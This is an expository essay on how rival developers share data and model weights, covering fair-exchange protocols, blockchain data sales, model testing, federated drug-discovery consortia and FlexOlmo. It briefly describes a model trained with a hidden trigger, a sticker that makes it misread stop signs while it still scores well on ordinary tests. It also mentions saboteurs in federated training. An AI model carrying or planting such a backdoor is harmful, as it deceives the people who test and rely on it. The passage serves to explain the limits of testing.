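The assumption is reasonable in this example, because the two firms left behind would otherwise lose all their customers. But those two firms may need months to negotiate a new agreement, and until then the firms that left have the whole market. Two firms might leave for those months of revenue alone, even if they expect to end up with a quarter of the market each.

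With gradual demand, a milder response to firms leaving cannot restore stability, because it only makes leaving more attractive. In the three-firm example, the response makes no difference, since a single firm left behind has nobody to share with.

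## Swapping files or weights when neither side trusts the other

In the exchanges described so far, a trusted server delivers whatever the parties have agreed on. Two developers that swap files directly have no such server, and the one that sends first may get nothing back. Letting the other side inspect the data first does not help, because once it has seen the data, it has less reason to give anything in return (Arrow's information paradox). Cryptographers have largely solved the delivery problem for files sold for money, but it is harder to show that a file is worth having, or to control what the recipient does with it afterwards.

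### Why two parties need a third

Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner's *Fair Exchange* sets three requirements for a fair exchange. First, if both parties follow the rules and both items match their descriptions, each party receives the other's item. Second, the exchange always ends for an honest party, in either success or failure. Third, if somebody cheats, no honest party gains or loses anything valuable.

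Garbinato and Rickebusch (2010) proved that no set of rules can guarantee a fair exchange between parties that may cheat, unless they all trust some participant from the start. This holds even if every message arrives within a known time. Pagnia and colleagues point out that internet messages have no such time limit, so a party waiting for a reply cannot tell a slow partner from one that has quit.

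At the start of an exchange, neither party can reconstruct the other's file, and at the end both can. Because each message adds only to what its recipient knows, one party must get everything it needs while the other still lacks something. That party can then cheat by sending nothing more. Agreeing to send both files at the same time does not help, because a cheater can wait for the other's file and then send nothing. Sending small pieces in turn reduces the cheater's lead but does not eliminate it.

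The simplest remedy is a trustee that collects both files, checks them and forwards them only if both are as described. But the trustee sees both parties' secrets and has to handle every exchange. Asokan, Shoup and Waidner designed an "optimistic" protocol that needs the trustee only if one party cheats or its computer crashes.

Pagnia and colleagues describe a way to prepare any file for such a protocol. Each developer encrypts its file with a random key, seals that key so that only the trustee can open it, and sends the encrypted file and sealed key to its partner with a signature. The developers then exchange their keys. If one key never arrives, the victim gives the trustee its own key and the sealed one, which the trustee opens. If the cheater sealed the wrong key, the trustee can prove who cheated but cannot recover the file.

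### Selling a file through a blockchain

*Atomic and Fair Data Exchange via Blockchain* (Tas, Seres and colleagues, 2024) uses a blockchain as the trusted third party. A blockchain is a public record that many computers maintain together. It can run smart contracts, which are small programs that hold money and release it under fixed conditions.

The Fair Data Exchange protocol keeps the file off the blockchain and uses a contract only to trade a key for the buyer's payment. A contract could instead hold the payment until the seller posts the file itself on the blockchain, but then anybody could read it. a16z crypto's *New paper alert* (2024), a summary by the protocol's designers, puts the price of storage on Ethereum at about $2,500 per megabyte in March 2024, so a file of 32 MiB (about 34 megabytes) would cost some $84,000 to post.

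The protocol requires a commitment, a short fingerprint of the file that the buyer has before the sale. To compute it, the file's owner writes the file as a list of numbers φ(1), φ(2), …, φ(ℓ) and treats them as values of a polynomial φ. Finding a different file with the same fingerprint is practically impossible. The sale then has four steps:

1. The seller picks a secret key s and computes a verification key, vk = h^s. It encrypts each number in the file as h_i^s · g^φ(i). Here g, h and h_i are public elements of a mathematical group in which it is easy to raise an element to a power but practically impossible to work out a large unknown power.
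2. The seller sends the buyer the encrypted file, vk and a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the buyer that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The statement is that the key behind vk will turn the encrypted file into the one with the agreed fingerprint.
3. The buyer checks the proof and locks its payment in a contract that specifies vk and a deadline.
4. The seller sends s to the contract, which checks that h^s equals vk and pays the seller. The buyer reads s from the blockchain and decrypts the file.

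If the seller does not send s before the deadline, the buyer can take its money back. Either side can stop at any point without cheating the other:

| Who stops, and when | Buyer's position | Seller's position |
|---|---|---|
| Seller, before sending the encrypted file | Has paid nothing | File still secret |
| Buyer, after receiving the encrypted file | Has paid nothing and cannot read the file | File still secret, but has spent time and bandwidth |
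| Seller, after the buyer has locked its payment | Gets its money back after the deadline, minus a fee | File still secret, no payment |
| Buyer, after the seller has sent the key | Can fetch the key and read the file at any time | Has the payment |

A malicious buyer can still waste the seller's resources by requesting encrypted files and never paying. a16z crypto considers this irrational and leaves it to future work, but a competitor might think it worthwhile. Requiring a small deposit from the buyer would discourage this. The seller also has to send the key s well before the deadline, because if it reaches the network too late, the buyer may be able to both read the file and reclaim its money. Since s becomes public, anyone who has intercepted the encrypted file can read it, so the seller should deliver the file over a private connection.

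### Running times and fees

In the designers' tests on Ethereum, a sale cost the seller less than $10 in fees and the buyer less than $1. The amount of data on the blockchain doesn't depend on the size of the file. Computation was the greater obstacle. According to *Plaintext-Scale Fair Data Exchange* (2025), producing the proof for a 32 MiB file took about 6,295 seconds, and a buyer could need hours to check a proof for a file of tens of megabytes. The encrypted file was also at least ten times as large as the original. The buyer has to decrypt each piece of the file by trial and error, so the seller must first cut the file into pieces small enough for this search.

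*Plaintext-Scale Fair Data Exchange* cuts the proof time to 4.8 seconds and the buyer's check to about one second for any file size. Its method first extends the file with an error-correcting code, which lets the buyer rebuild the file even if some pieces are wrong. A seller would have to spoil a large share of the pieces to do any harm, so a proof about a random sample is enough to catch the cheating. At the common security level of 128 bits, the sample contains 128 pieces if the code doubles the file's length, and 1,280 if it adds a tenth.

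A second version in the same paper encrypts most of the file by a faster method, so that the encrypted file is less than 50% larger than the original. *Efficient Fair Data Exchange without In-Circuit Public-Key Operations* (Kim, Kim and Oh, 2026) speeds up the proof for this kind of encryption, cutting the seller's computation from 179.6 to 2.75 seconds for a 2 MiB file that encryption enlarges by a tenth. Fees have also fallen. Payment through the Lightning Network, which handles fast Bitcoin payments outside the blockchain, costs less than one cent and takes a few seconds.

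These files are tiny compared with the weights of a large model. Seven billion weights of two bytes each take up 14 gigabytes, almost 7,000 times the size of the file in Kim, Kim and Oh's test. Even with their method, the seller would have to send more than 15 gigabytes.

### Swapping one file for another

Fair Data Exchange lets a buyer and seller exchange money for a file. Two developers cannot use it in the same way to swap weights, because a public blockchain can hold money, but any decryption key posted there is visible to everyone. Whichever developer posts its key first lets the other decrypt its file without having to post a key in return.

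The developers could instead use a deposit. The first posts its key, and if the second does not post its own before the deadline, the contract gives the second's deposit to the first. Suppose the second developer's weights are worth $5 million to the first, and handing them over would cost the second $4 million in lost customers. A deposit of $5 million would compensate the first developer in full and give the second a reason to deliver. But neither is likely to know the other's figures, so they may set the deposit too low. Pagnia and colleagues consider compensation a weaker form of fairness than delivery, and require that the victim value the two equally.

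### When the agreed file is useless

A buyer that receives the file with the agreed fingerprint may still find it worthless. Fair Data Exchange was designed for data that Ethereum's computers may delete after about 18 days. Anyone who has kept a copy can sell it, and the buyer can find the fingerprint on the blockchain. But when a rival sells a private dataset, the fingerprint comes from the seller. The proof confirms only that the buyer will receive the file that matches the fingerprint, even if that file is random noise.

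Since the protocol also allows selling part of a file, a buyer could first buy a random sample. If a tenth of 10,000 images are junk, a sample of 50 will include at least one of them 99.5% of the time. Sampling is much worse at finding duplicates. If the seller has only 5,000 images and lists each one twice, a sample of 50 will contain a matching pair only about 12% of the time. With only one seller, the buyer also can't statistically compare the data with other contributors' data.

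A trustee could examine the whole file with a program that the buyer supplies. Pagnia and colleagues warn that such a program might send the file to the buyer and then report that the file failed the test. The trustee therefore has to run the program in a sandbox, a closed environment that blocks communication. The seller can also cheat if it knows the test. For example, if the program only looks for certain keywords, the seller can write a worthless text that contains them all.

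The essay *reinforcement learning from market feedback and other uses* attributes the inspection problem to buyers being unable to promise to forget what they have seen. A language model can examine information, decide whether to buy it and keep no memory of it. The model has to run on a machine where the buyer cannot record what it reads, and its answer has to be short, such as a yes or no, because a detailed review could contain the most valuable parts of the data. Reading a dataset may also not show how much it would add to the buyer's own data. A better test would train a model on both datasets and report only the improvement.

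### Testing a model before handing over its weights

The buyer of a model can test it without seeing its weights. The seller first commits to the weights by giving the buyer their fingerprint. The buyer chooses the test cases only after receiving the fingerprint, so the seller cannot train the model on them. After the test, the seller must deliver weights that match the fingerprint, which prevents it from testing a good model and selling a poor one.

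The seller can run the test itself and give a zero-knowledge proof that the answers came from the committed weights. To do this, the seller translates the model's calculations into a long list of equations and proves that it knows weights that satisfy them and match the fingerprint. The buyer does not have to trust anyone, but producing the proof takes far more computation than running the model. The computation also grows with the number of test cases, which determines how precise the result is. If a model's true accuracy is 90%, a test with 1,000 cases has a margin of error of about 1.9 percentage points, and halving that margin takes 4,000 cases.

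Secure hardware avoids most of this computation. Some processors have a sealed area that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The seller loads its encrypted weights there, and the buyer loads its encrypted test cases. The processor releases only the score, with a signature that identifies the program it ran. The seller never sees the test cases, so the buyer can use them again with other sellers. However, both sides have to trust the manufacturer, and researchers have broken into several such designs. If the developers accept that risk, the same hardware could also hold both files and release them together, which a public blockchain cannot do.

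A neutral tester, such as a laboratory that both sides trust, can do the same job without special hardware. It runs the model on the buyer's cases and signs a statement that links the score to the fingerprint. Its staff could leak the weights, so the seller has to trust them as it would a trustee. For large models, a neutral tester or secure hardware is probably more practical than a zero-knowledge proof.

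None of these methods shows that a model is safe to use. A carmaker could train a driving model to misread any stop sign with a certain sticker on it, then sell the model to a rival. Ordinary tests would almost never include that sticker, so the model would get a high score.

### What happens after delivery

No swap protocol stops a recipient from copying a readable file, reselling it or using it for purposes the other side never agreed to.

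Resale can also ruin the original owner's business. Suppose a dataset is worth $1 million to each of ten firms. Once one firm has bought it, two possible sellers may undercut each other until the price is close to zero. Firms that expect this will wait for the price to fall, so the owner may struggle to sell even one copy for $1 million. Leppälä argues that an original source can keep its advantage after the first sale, because buyers may consider it more reliable than a reseller. Fair Data Exchange weakens that argument, because a reseller can prove that its copy has the same fingerprint as the original.

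The owner can watermark each buyer's copy with a different hidden pattern, so that it can trace a leak to the firm responsible. A watermark does not prevent leaks, and the recipient may be able to remove it, for example by training the model further. Watermarking also gives each copy a different fingerprint, so buyers can no longer check theirs against a common public one. Pagnia and colleagues note the same problem with individually watermarked software.

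A licence can forbid resale or limit a dataset to a certain use, such as medical research. But the owner has to discover and prove a breach, and it may be hard to show from outside that a rival trained a model on a particular dataset. Pagnia and colleagues add that lawsuits are expensive and their outcomes uncertain. Licences are therefore most useful between established companies that have assets to lose and are subject to the same courts.

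The owner can also provide access without handing over the files or weights, by answering a partner's queries with its model or letting the partner train on its data inside the owner's computer system. The partner then risks having the owner see its queries or cut off its access at a bad moment. This arrangement does not fully prevent copying, since a partner may be able to imitate a model by collecting enough of its answers.

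### Small instalments

Developers that expect a long relationship can limit their risk by exchanging a little at a time. eMediator, an electronic commerce system described by Sandholm (1999), includes a planner that splits an exchange into chunks so that anonymous parties can trade without anyone to enforce the deal.

Suppose two carmakers swap a batch of driving data every month. Each batch is worth 3 to the recipient and costs the sender 1 in lost customers, so each carmaker gains 2 a month. A carmaker that withholds its batch gains 3 that month, but its partner then stops sending data.

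This threat fails if both know that the December batch will be the last. Neither has a reason to send it, because withholding it saves 1 and there is no later trade to lose. In November, both know that nothing will arrive in December whatever they do, so neither has a reason to send the November batch. The same reasoning applies to October and every earlier month, so the exchange never starts.

If the carmakers do not know when the exchange will end, honesty can pay. Let p be the probability, after each month, that the relationship continues for another. The expected gain from honest exchange is then

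2 + 2p + 2p² + … = 2/(1 − p)

while a carmaker that cheats at once gets 3 and nothing more. Honesty is at least as good if p is one third or more.

A known last date does no harm if cheating is costly enough, for example because other partners hear about it. *(Im)possibility of Safe Exchange Mechanism Design* (Sandholm and Wang, 2002) includes such costs among the factors that determine whether a safe exchange is possible, along with transfer costs and escrow fees. A carmaker saves only 1 by withholding the December batch, so it will send the batch if cheating would lose it more than 1 in business elsewhere. With weekly batches, a loss of about a quarter of that would be enough, although the carmakers would have to prepare and check four times as many deliveries.

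Instalments are less suitable for model weights, because nearly all of the file's value arrives with the last piece. With a fixed dataset, the earlier batches are worth more. In the running example, a developer with 10,000 data points that receives another 10,000 in ten equal batches gains 0.00093 in accuracy from the first batch but only 0.00037 from the last. The threat to stop sending data therefore weakens as the exchange goes on. The threat stays stronger between carmakers that keep recording new roads and traffic conditions, because next month's batch will contain something that neither of them has yet.

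## Drug companies that train models together

Several groups of competing drug companies already train models together. The largest project was MELLODDY, which ran from June 2019 to May 2022. Its ten drug companies included AstraZeneca, Bayer, GSK, Novartis and Janssen (part of Johnson & Johnson). The AI company Owkin coordinated it, and universities and technology firms such as Nvidia took part. The European Union and the drug industry's European federation funded it through their joint research programme, the Innovative Medicines Initiative.

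The companies wanted to predict how a molecule would behave in laboratory tests, for instance whether it would act on a target protein or be toxic. Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues (2022) explain in *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* that the companies had gathered test results over decades and kept them as trade secrets, because patents did not yet cover most of them. According to *Splitting chemical structure data sets for federated privacy-preserving machine learning*, even the similarity between two companies' molecules was sensitive information.

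### A shared trunk and private heads

Each company had its own ways of testing molecules, so the ten had few prediction tasks in common. MELLODDY therefore split the model into two parts:

h = σ(W₀x)

ŷ_n = W_n · h

Here x is a molecule's fingerprint, a list of numbers that describes its chemical structure, and σ is a fixed function. All ten companies jointly trained the trunk, W₀, which turns the fingerprint into a more useful description, h. Only company n ever had the head, W_n, which turns h into predictions for that company's tests.

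The main tasks drew on about 100 million measurements from over 40,000 tests of some 20 million molecules. The companies also trained on about 2 billion measurements from simpler screening tests, but did not use these to judge the results.

Anyone who sees a single company's update to the trunk can tell with over 90% accuracy whether that company trained on a particular molecule. So the companies hid their updates behind random numbers that cancel out in the total. Suppose two of them want to change one weight by 3 and by 5, and agree on the random number 40. The first adds 40 and sends 43, and the second subtracts 40 and sends −35. The server adds these to get 8 without having access to either update. In MELLODDY, each company also added a number that the companies shared but kept from the server, so the server could not read the total either.

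If a company left midway, the others could learn about its molecules by comparing the totals from before and after its departure. So all ten had to take part in every round. Oldenhof and colleagues suggest that contracts could allow companies to join or leave only in groups.

### Small gains for all ten

Every company got better predictions from joint training than from its own data alone. Oldenhof and colleagues report that joint training typically closed 4% of the gap between a company's own model and a perfect one in classifying molecules as active or inactive, and 2% in estimating how active they are. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* puts the companies' own classification scores at 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 is perfect. Closing 4% of the gap would take a company from 0.7 to about 0.712. For estimates of activity, the scores started at 0.3 to 0.4, and closing 2%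 of the gap would take a company from 0.35 to 0.363.

The range of molecules for which the models gave confident predictions grew by about 10%, which may matter more to a company exploring unfamiliar chemistry. The project's main results paper, *MELLODDY* (2022), found much larger improvements for safety tests and pharmacokinetics (how the body absorbs, distributes and breaks down a drug). More data kept helping, but with diminishing returns. Computing for the final year cost $1.19 million, or about $119,000 per company.

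The gains were also uneven. In *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* (Amsen, 2026), Andrew Buchanan, a former principal scientist at AstraZeneca, says that companies that put in a lot of data got little out, while those that put in a little got more. Diminishing returns would produce this pattern. In the running example, if a developer with 90,000 data points pools them with another's 10,000, the developer with less data gains 40 times as much accuracy as the other.

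In Apheris' *Where ADMET models break and why federation is the right fix*, a scientist who led AstraZeneca's contribution to MELLODDY argues that volume was not the only factor, because the largest gains came where several companies had run similar tests on similar molecules. Apheris sells federated learning software, so it has an interest in persuading large companies that they would benefit too.

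### No reward for larger contributors

MELLODDY gave every company the same trunk, as under simple pooling, no matter how much data the company supplied. Each data point had equal weight in training, so companies with more data had more influence on the trunk. The project also considered weightings that gave the companies more equal influence, but weighting data points equally worked better for the joint model.

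Rewarding companies by contribution would have been hard to add, because the random numbers that protected a company's update also hid how useful it was. Besides, each company could have kept the trunk from the last round, as under RealFM. The platform did allow one conditional exchange, in which companies that used the same commercial safety tests could train a common head for them. Only companies that contributed data for these tests would receive that head.

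The companies checked software and data formats more closely than the data itself. Each company prepared its data on its own premises, using a common manual and shared software that checked whether values were plausible. An outside firm audited the platform's security, and at least three drug companies had to review every later change to the code. But each company chose which tests to include, and nobody else could inspect its measurements, so it could have held back its best data.

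Oldenhof and colleagues considered sabotage unlikely because a saboteur that also needs a good model could hurt itself more than the others. Dorner and colleagues studied saboteurs that avoid this harm by subtracting their own noise from the server's reply. Doing so would have been harder in MELLODDY, because the other companies' later updates would have built on the spoiled trunk. The case against sabotage still depends on each company caring more about its own model than about harming its rivals, which the project did not test.

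After the funding ended in 2022, all ten companies planned to use the models in their own research, and the project published its code. Owkin invited companies to form new consortia, according to Medical Valley EMN's *MELLODDY project has successfully demonstrated that collaborating in AI for drug discovery*. Some of the ten have since joined other projects. Amgen, AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson are members of FAITE, a pilot for antibodies and other biologic drugs, along with AbbVie and UCB, which had not taken part in MELLODDY.

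### Lilly's offer to smaller companies

Eli Lilly launched TuneLab in September 2025. It gives selected biotechnology companies free access to models trained on Lilly's own data, which cost over $1 billion to produce and covers hundreds of thousands of molecules, according to DCAT Value Chain Insights' *Lilly Launches AI Drug-Discovery Platform for Biotech Partners*. In return, the partners train the models on their own data and send back updates. Drug Discovery News' *Eli Lilly's new AI platform could boost biotechs' productivity with a catch* reports that TuneLab started with 18 models and that Lilly claims no intellectual property from its partners, though they help Lilly improve its own models.

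An unnamed third party hosts the platform, although Drug Discovery News reports that Lilly combines the updates and redistributes the improved models. Lilly also decides who may join. Over 600 companies applied, and Lilly had accepted about 50 by April 2026. Amsen reports that Lilly interviews applicants about the rigour of their science to avoid unbalanced participation. PharmiWeb's *Lilly's TuneLab democratises AI drug discovery for biotech startups* (2025) lists Insitro, Circle Pharma, Firefly Bio and Superluminal Medicines among the early partners.

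Partners' rights in the improved models are less clear than the terms of access. The law firm Goodwin's *Proprietary Data and Specialist AI* (2026) finds no established answer to who owns improvements that come from partners' use, or what rights a partner has in a model that its data helped train. A partner that leaves may also be unable to withdraw its contribution, because deleting the original data does not remove its influence from the model's weights.

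Lilly does not appear to have published measurements of how much its partners' updates have improved the models. Because of diminishing returns, each small partner probably adds little unless its molecules differ from Lilly's. But Lilly may lose little by helping them, since small biotechnology companies are often potential suppliers of new drugs rather than direct rivals.

### Joint training of protein-structure models

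Another group of companies has jointly trained OpenFold3, an open-source model from Mohammed AlQuraishi's laboratory at Columbia University. It predicts the combined shape of a protein and a molecule attached to it, which helps chemists design drugs. Only about 10,600 of the more than 240,000 protein structures in the main public archive contain an approved or experimental drug, according to Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network*. Drug companies hold many more such structures privately.

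AbbVie and Johnson & Johnson started the project in March 2025. Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb and Takeda joined that October. Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation* describes how the training worked. Each company supplied several thousand structures and 16 graphics processors, which ran for nearly a month. The companies agreed on quality standards, but each checked its own data. Each round finished only after all five had sent their updates, partly so that they would contribute equally. A company that was not ready had to wait for the next training cycle.

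The companies then tested the model on 1,056 private structures that they had kept out of training. Apheris' *AlphaFold is running out of data* reports that the share of high-quality predictions of where protein and molecule meet rose from 35.6% to 52.1%, and the share of molecules placed correctly rose from 28.9% to 46.8%. These gains are not directly comparable with MELLODDY's far smaller ones, because MELLODDY compared joint training with each company's own model, while these figures compare it with a model trained only on public data. A company could have got part of the gain by training on its own structures alone. Apheris reports that the joint model also beat every model trained on one company's data, but does not give the margin in its summary.

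Companies that take part in a training project receive the resulting model and own its weights. Amsen wrote in April 2026 that the training would improve the public tool for everyone, but this does not match Apheris' description of the terms. Human Progress' *Drug firms are building their own version of AlphaFold*, which quotes *Nature*, also says the consortium had no plans to release its model to outsiders.

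Apheris runs the server and handles planning and contracts. Its network now has nine members, which choose which projects to join. In the second project, AISB Bind, AbbVie, AstraZeneca, Bristol Myers Squibb and Johnson & Johnson are training a model to predict how tightly molecules bind to proteins. Three of the four had taken part in the first project, so they evidently thought the collaboration worth repeating.

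| | MELLODDY | TuneLab | Joint OpenFold3 training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Ten drug companies | Lilly and about 50 smaller companies | Five drug companies |
| Each contributes | Updates to the trunk | Updates to Lilly's models | Updates to the whole model, and computing |
| Each receives | The same trunk | Access to the improved models | The same model, with ownership |
| Server | Owkin | Unnamed third party | Apheris |
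| Published gain | 2% to 4% of the gap to perfection, compared with own model | No figures found | 17 to 18 percentage points, compared with public version |

### Why free riding may have been mild

Under simple pooling, Karimireddy and colleagues' theorem predicts that only the lowest-cost developer collects data, yet all ten companies in MELLODDY supplied some. The theorem concerns the decision to collect data, so this does not refute it. The companies had tested their molecules to find drugs and would have done so without MELLODDY. To contribute the results, they only had to prepare the data, provide computing and accept some risk to their secrets. Testing the theorem would require measuring whether companies run fewer new experiments once they can rely on their rivals' data.

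It is also unknown how much data the companies held back, so the evidence that free riding was mild is indirect. All ten companies reported benefits, and several later joined similar projects. The design of MELLODDY probably helped limit free riding, because a company with no test results could not have trained a head, and the trunk cannot make predictions without one. But a company could have uploaded half its data and used the rest to train a better head afterwards.

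The same is possible with protein structures. Apheris now offers software that lets members adapt a jointly trained model to their own data. A company could therefore keep its most valuable structures out of the joint training and add them privately later. It would get a model suited to its own research without its rivals benefiting from those structures.

Contracts and a small circle of partners make some kinds of free riding easier to spot. If one of five companies misses a training round, the others notice. AbbVie and Johnson & Johnson both belong to FAITE and to Apheris' two projects, so a company with a bad reputation in one could lose its place in another. I infer this threat from the membership lists; the companies have not cited it themselves. It cannot deter a company from withholding data that no one else knows it has.

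Taking part also costs money. Each company in the OpenFold3 project had to provide its own processors, and Apheris lists licensing and sponsored research among the possible further costs. These costs probably discourage companies that have little use for the model, but they do not give a company that has already paid any reason to contribute its best data.

Companies may also have little to lose by helping each other predict safety and pharmacokinetics, where MELLODDY's gains were largest. Better predictions in these areas help a company discard bad candidates early, but its profits depend on the molecules it keeps, and those stayed secret. Companies have even shared safety data directly. *A Simple Framework for Collaborative Development of Predictive Models* describes how they shared over 10,000 drug-safety studies in the eTRANSAFE project and treated the work as outside the area where they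 compete. This explanation fits AISB Bind less well, because predicting which molecules bind to a target is closer to the search for new drugs.

The theorem should apply best to data that companies would collect only to train models. Demand for such data is growing because, as BioCentury's *Federated learning tests its limits in drug discovery* (2026) points out, joint training cannot make up for experiments that nobody has run. Ola Engkvist, who worked on MELLODDY at AstraZeneca, told Amsen that producing new data together and publishing it might be better than making federated learning more complex. AstraZeneca has joined Ligand-AI, which is led by Pfizer and the Structural Genomics Consortium and measures how proteins interact with billions of small molecules. Anyone may use the results, including companies that contribute nothing.

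## Developers of large language models

Drug companies can train a model together and still keep secret the molecules they profit from. A developer of language models sells the model itself, so sharing it means giving rivals the product. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear to pool training data or train models together. As of late 2026, developers pass on the following:

| What | Who gets it | What comes back |
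|---|---|---|
| Weights of open models | Anyone who downloads them | Nothing, or a credit |
| Answers from closed models | Users, who may not train rival models on them | Fees |
| Signs that somebody is copying a model | Other developers, cloud companies, authorities | Similar information |
| Full reasoning behind an answer | Usually nobody outside the company | – |
| Training data and methods of closed models | Nobody outside the company, apart from what it publishes | – |

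The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, confirms that companies typically hide a model's full reasoning from users. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) left out the model's size, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. Safety work is a partial exception to this secrecy. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's models and published the results.

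### Joining separately trained parts

FlexOlmo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, shows how organisations could build a model together without pooling their data. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, describe the method. Each layer of an ordinary language model contains a feedforward network, which processes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. FlexOlmo has several such networks in each layer, called experts, and a router that picks the most suitable ones for each token:

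y = Σ softmax(r_i · x) · M_i(x), summed over the experts with the highest scores r_i · x

Here x is a list of numbers that represents the token, M_i is expert i, and r_i is a list of numbers that describes the kind of text expert i is good at. The softmax function turns the scores into weights.

The training has three steps:

1. Ai2 trains a public model with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of public text, and gives every data owner a copy.
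2. Each owner adds a second expert, which starts as a duplicate of the public one, and trains it on 50 billion tokens of its own data. It also trains its own r_i. Everything else stays frozen.
3. The owners hand over their experts and their lists r_i, and Ai2 combines them into one model.

The owners never communicate during training, but their experts still work together because each has learned to complement the same frozen public expert. In a smaller test with four datasets, a variant without this shared reference point scored 38.8 on average, compared with 46.7 for the normal method.

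The full model has eight experts and 37 billion parameters, and uses four experts at a time. These are some of its scores:

| Model | Average of all tests | Maths | Code | News writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public data only | 42.4 | 8.2 | 1.1 | 76.0 |
| Maths owner alone | 41.8 | 53.1 | 15.8 | 42.6 |
| Code owner alone | 30.7 | 6.0 | 21.0 | 45.1 |
| News owner alone | 32.5 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 77.7 |
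| FlexOlmo | 52.4 | 48.5 | 17.2 | 80.7 |

The average rises by 24% over the public model. The paper's abstract gives 41%, which does not match this table. The best earlier method of combining separately trained models scored 47.6. Pooling the data would still have been better, at least with enough computing. In the test with four datasets, a model trained on all the data scored 51.5 and FlexOlmo scored 47.8, but the pooled model took about twice as much computation to train.

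The maths owner's own model was better at maths than the jointly trained FlexOlmo, and the code owner's was better at code. If these two owners cared only about their speciality, they would gain nothing from joint training, but they would lose nothing either, because each can keep its own model. The news owner would gain, because FlexOlmo was better at news writing than that owner's model.

### Protection without a duty to contribute

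An owner can withdraw by having its expert and its list r_i removed, and the others do not need to retrain anything. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news but hardly changed on other tasks. Ai2 (2025) quotes its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, as saying that an owner could opt out "without any major damage at inference time" (when people use the model).

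The method also protects the data fairly well. Shi and colleagues gave the models the first 32 tokens of 10,000 documents from the maths data and generated ten continuations of each. FlexOlmo reproduced 0.7% of the documents almost exactly. A model trained only on the maths data reproduced 1.6%, and the public model, which was not trained on that data, reproduced 0.1%. For private or sensitive data, the researchers recommend using a formal privacy method during training.

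None of this prevents free riding. The paper has no rule for rewarding owners for their contributions or checking what they contributed. Ai2 has released the finished model for anyone to download, so an organisation that contributes nothing gets the same model as one that spent heavily on an expert. The experiments also do not show how owners would behave, because Ai2's researchers assembled all seven "private" datasets themselves, using data such as news pages, Reddit posts and academic papers to stand in for the holdings of separate organisations.

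The right to withdraw is also limited, because removing an expert from a model Ai2 hosts does not remove it from copies others have downloaded.

The design could nevertheless make a rule against free riding easier to apply. A server that hosted the experts without releasing them could give each participant access only to the experts of those it had exchanged with, much as in one-for-one data exchange. The server could also measure contributions with less computation. Exact Shapley values for seven owners would normally require training 127 models, but with FlexOlmo the server could test each combination by switching experts on and off, without further training.

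Rewarding owners for how often the model uses their experts would be simpler but riskier. In its *FlexOlmo* code repository, Ai2 promises contributors attribution whenever the model uses their data to produce an answer. If attribution brought payment, owners would have a reason to inflate their experts' use. Each owner trains its own r_i, the list of numbers used to score its expert, and doubling every number in it doubles the score. If a token scores 2 for one expert and 1.5 for another, the second expert's owner could raise its score to 3 and overtake the first without improving the expert. To prevent this, the server would have to put all the lists on a common scale or measure how much each expert improves the answers.

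### Giving weights away

A developer that releases a model's weights gives up this kind of control. Anyone, including direct rivals, can run the model, adapt it or build a product on it. In mid-2025 the best-known open models included Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's R1. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent US developers now build products on Chinese open models. The Chinese developers chose to release these models, and the US developers owe them nothing beyond what the licence requires.

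Using a released model without giving anything back is free riding, but it does not harm the developer the way an idle member harms a data pool. The developer released the model knowing that most users would contribute nothing, so it must expect to gain in some other way.

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* gives one account of that gain. In it, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) study a developer that faces a new rival in the second of two periods. In the first period, the developer sets a fee w, which may be high or low, and a degree of openness η. A customer then spends effort adapting the model to its product. Reaching quality Q costs it

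cQ²/(1 + η)

so openness makes adaptation cheaper. The customer earns θ − w for each unit of quality, where θ is what its own users bring in. Its best choice is therefore

Q = (θ − w)(1 + η)/(2c)

In the second period, the customer may switch to the rival, which always charges the low fee. The cost of adapting the rival's model is again divided by 1 + η, because the rival has learned from whatever the developer revealed in the first period. The cost of adapting the original developer's model is divided by 1 + kQ, because the customer has gained experience with it. The number k, which Xu and colleagues call the strength of the "data flywheel", measures how much this experience helps.

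For example, let θ = 1 and c = 0.5, let η range from 0 to 1, and let the two possible fees be 0.5 and 0.1. Suppose that both developers are fully open in the second period, which is the last, and that the customer considers one period at a time. The developer's best choices are then:

| Value of experience, k | Openness at first | Fee at first | Fee later | Revenue at first | Revenue later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
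| 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 | – | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 4.10 |

When experience hardly matters, the developer can keep the customer only by revealing very little, so it does better to be fully open, charge a high fee and leave the second period to the rival. Xu and colleagues call this strategy Harvest. When experience matters somewhat, the developer holds back just enough to keep the customer (Defend). When experience matters a lot, the developer can be fully open again, because the customer would lose too much by switching. It then charges little at first to encourage use and more later (Dominate).

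They also warn that a legal duty to be open can leave users worse off. When the best degree of openness is high but not complete, forcing the developer to reveal everything may lead it to give up on the second period and charge the high fee at once. Its customers then invest less in their products. This result may depend partly on the assumption that only two fees are possible, since a developer that could raise its fee slightly might not need to change its whole strategy.

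### Stated reasons and licence terms

Meta has explained its openness differently. In a 2024 letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that selling access to models is not Meta's business, and that Meta does not want to depend on a competitor's closed system. In the theoretical model, all of the developer's revenue comes from fees, so it doesn't cover such a company. A firm that earns its money from advertising can gain from cheap, widely used AI models even if it never charges for one. In 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released, citing safety. A company following the Defend strategy would also be careful about its releases, so the behaviour alone doesn't reveal the motive.

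Developers can use licences to treat customers and rivals differently, whereas Xu and colleagues assume a single level of openness for both. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 (2024) is free for most users, but a company that had more than 700 million monthly users when the model was released must ask Meta for permission. Meta can therefore give small firms the full benefit of the model while refusing its largest competitors.

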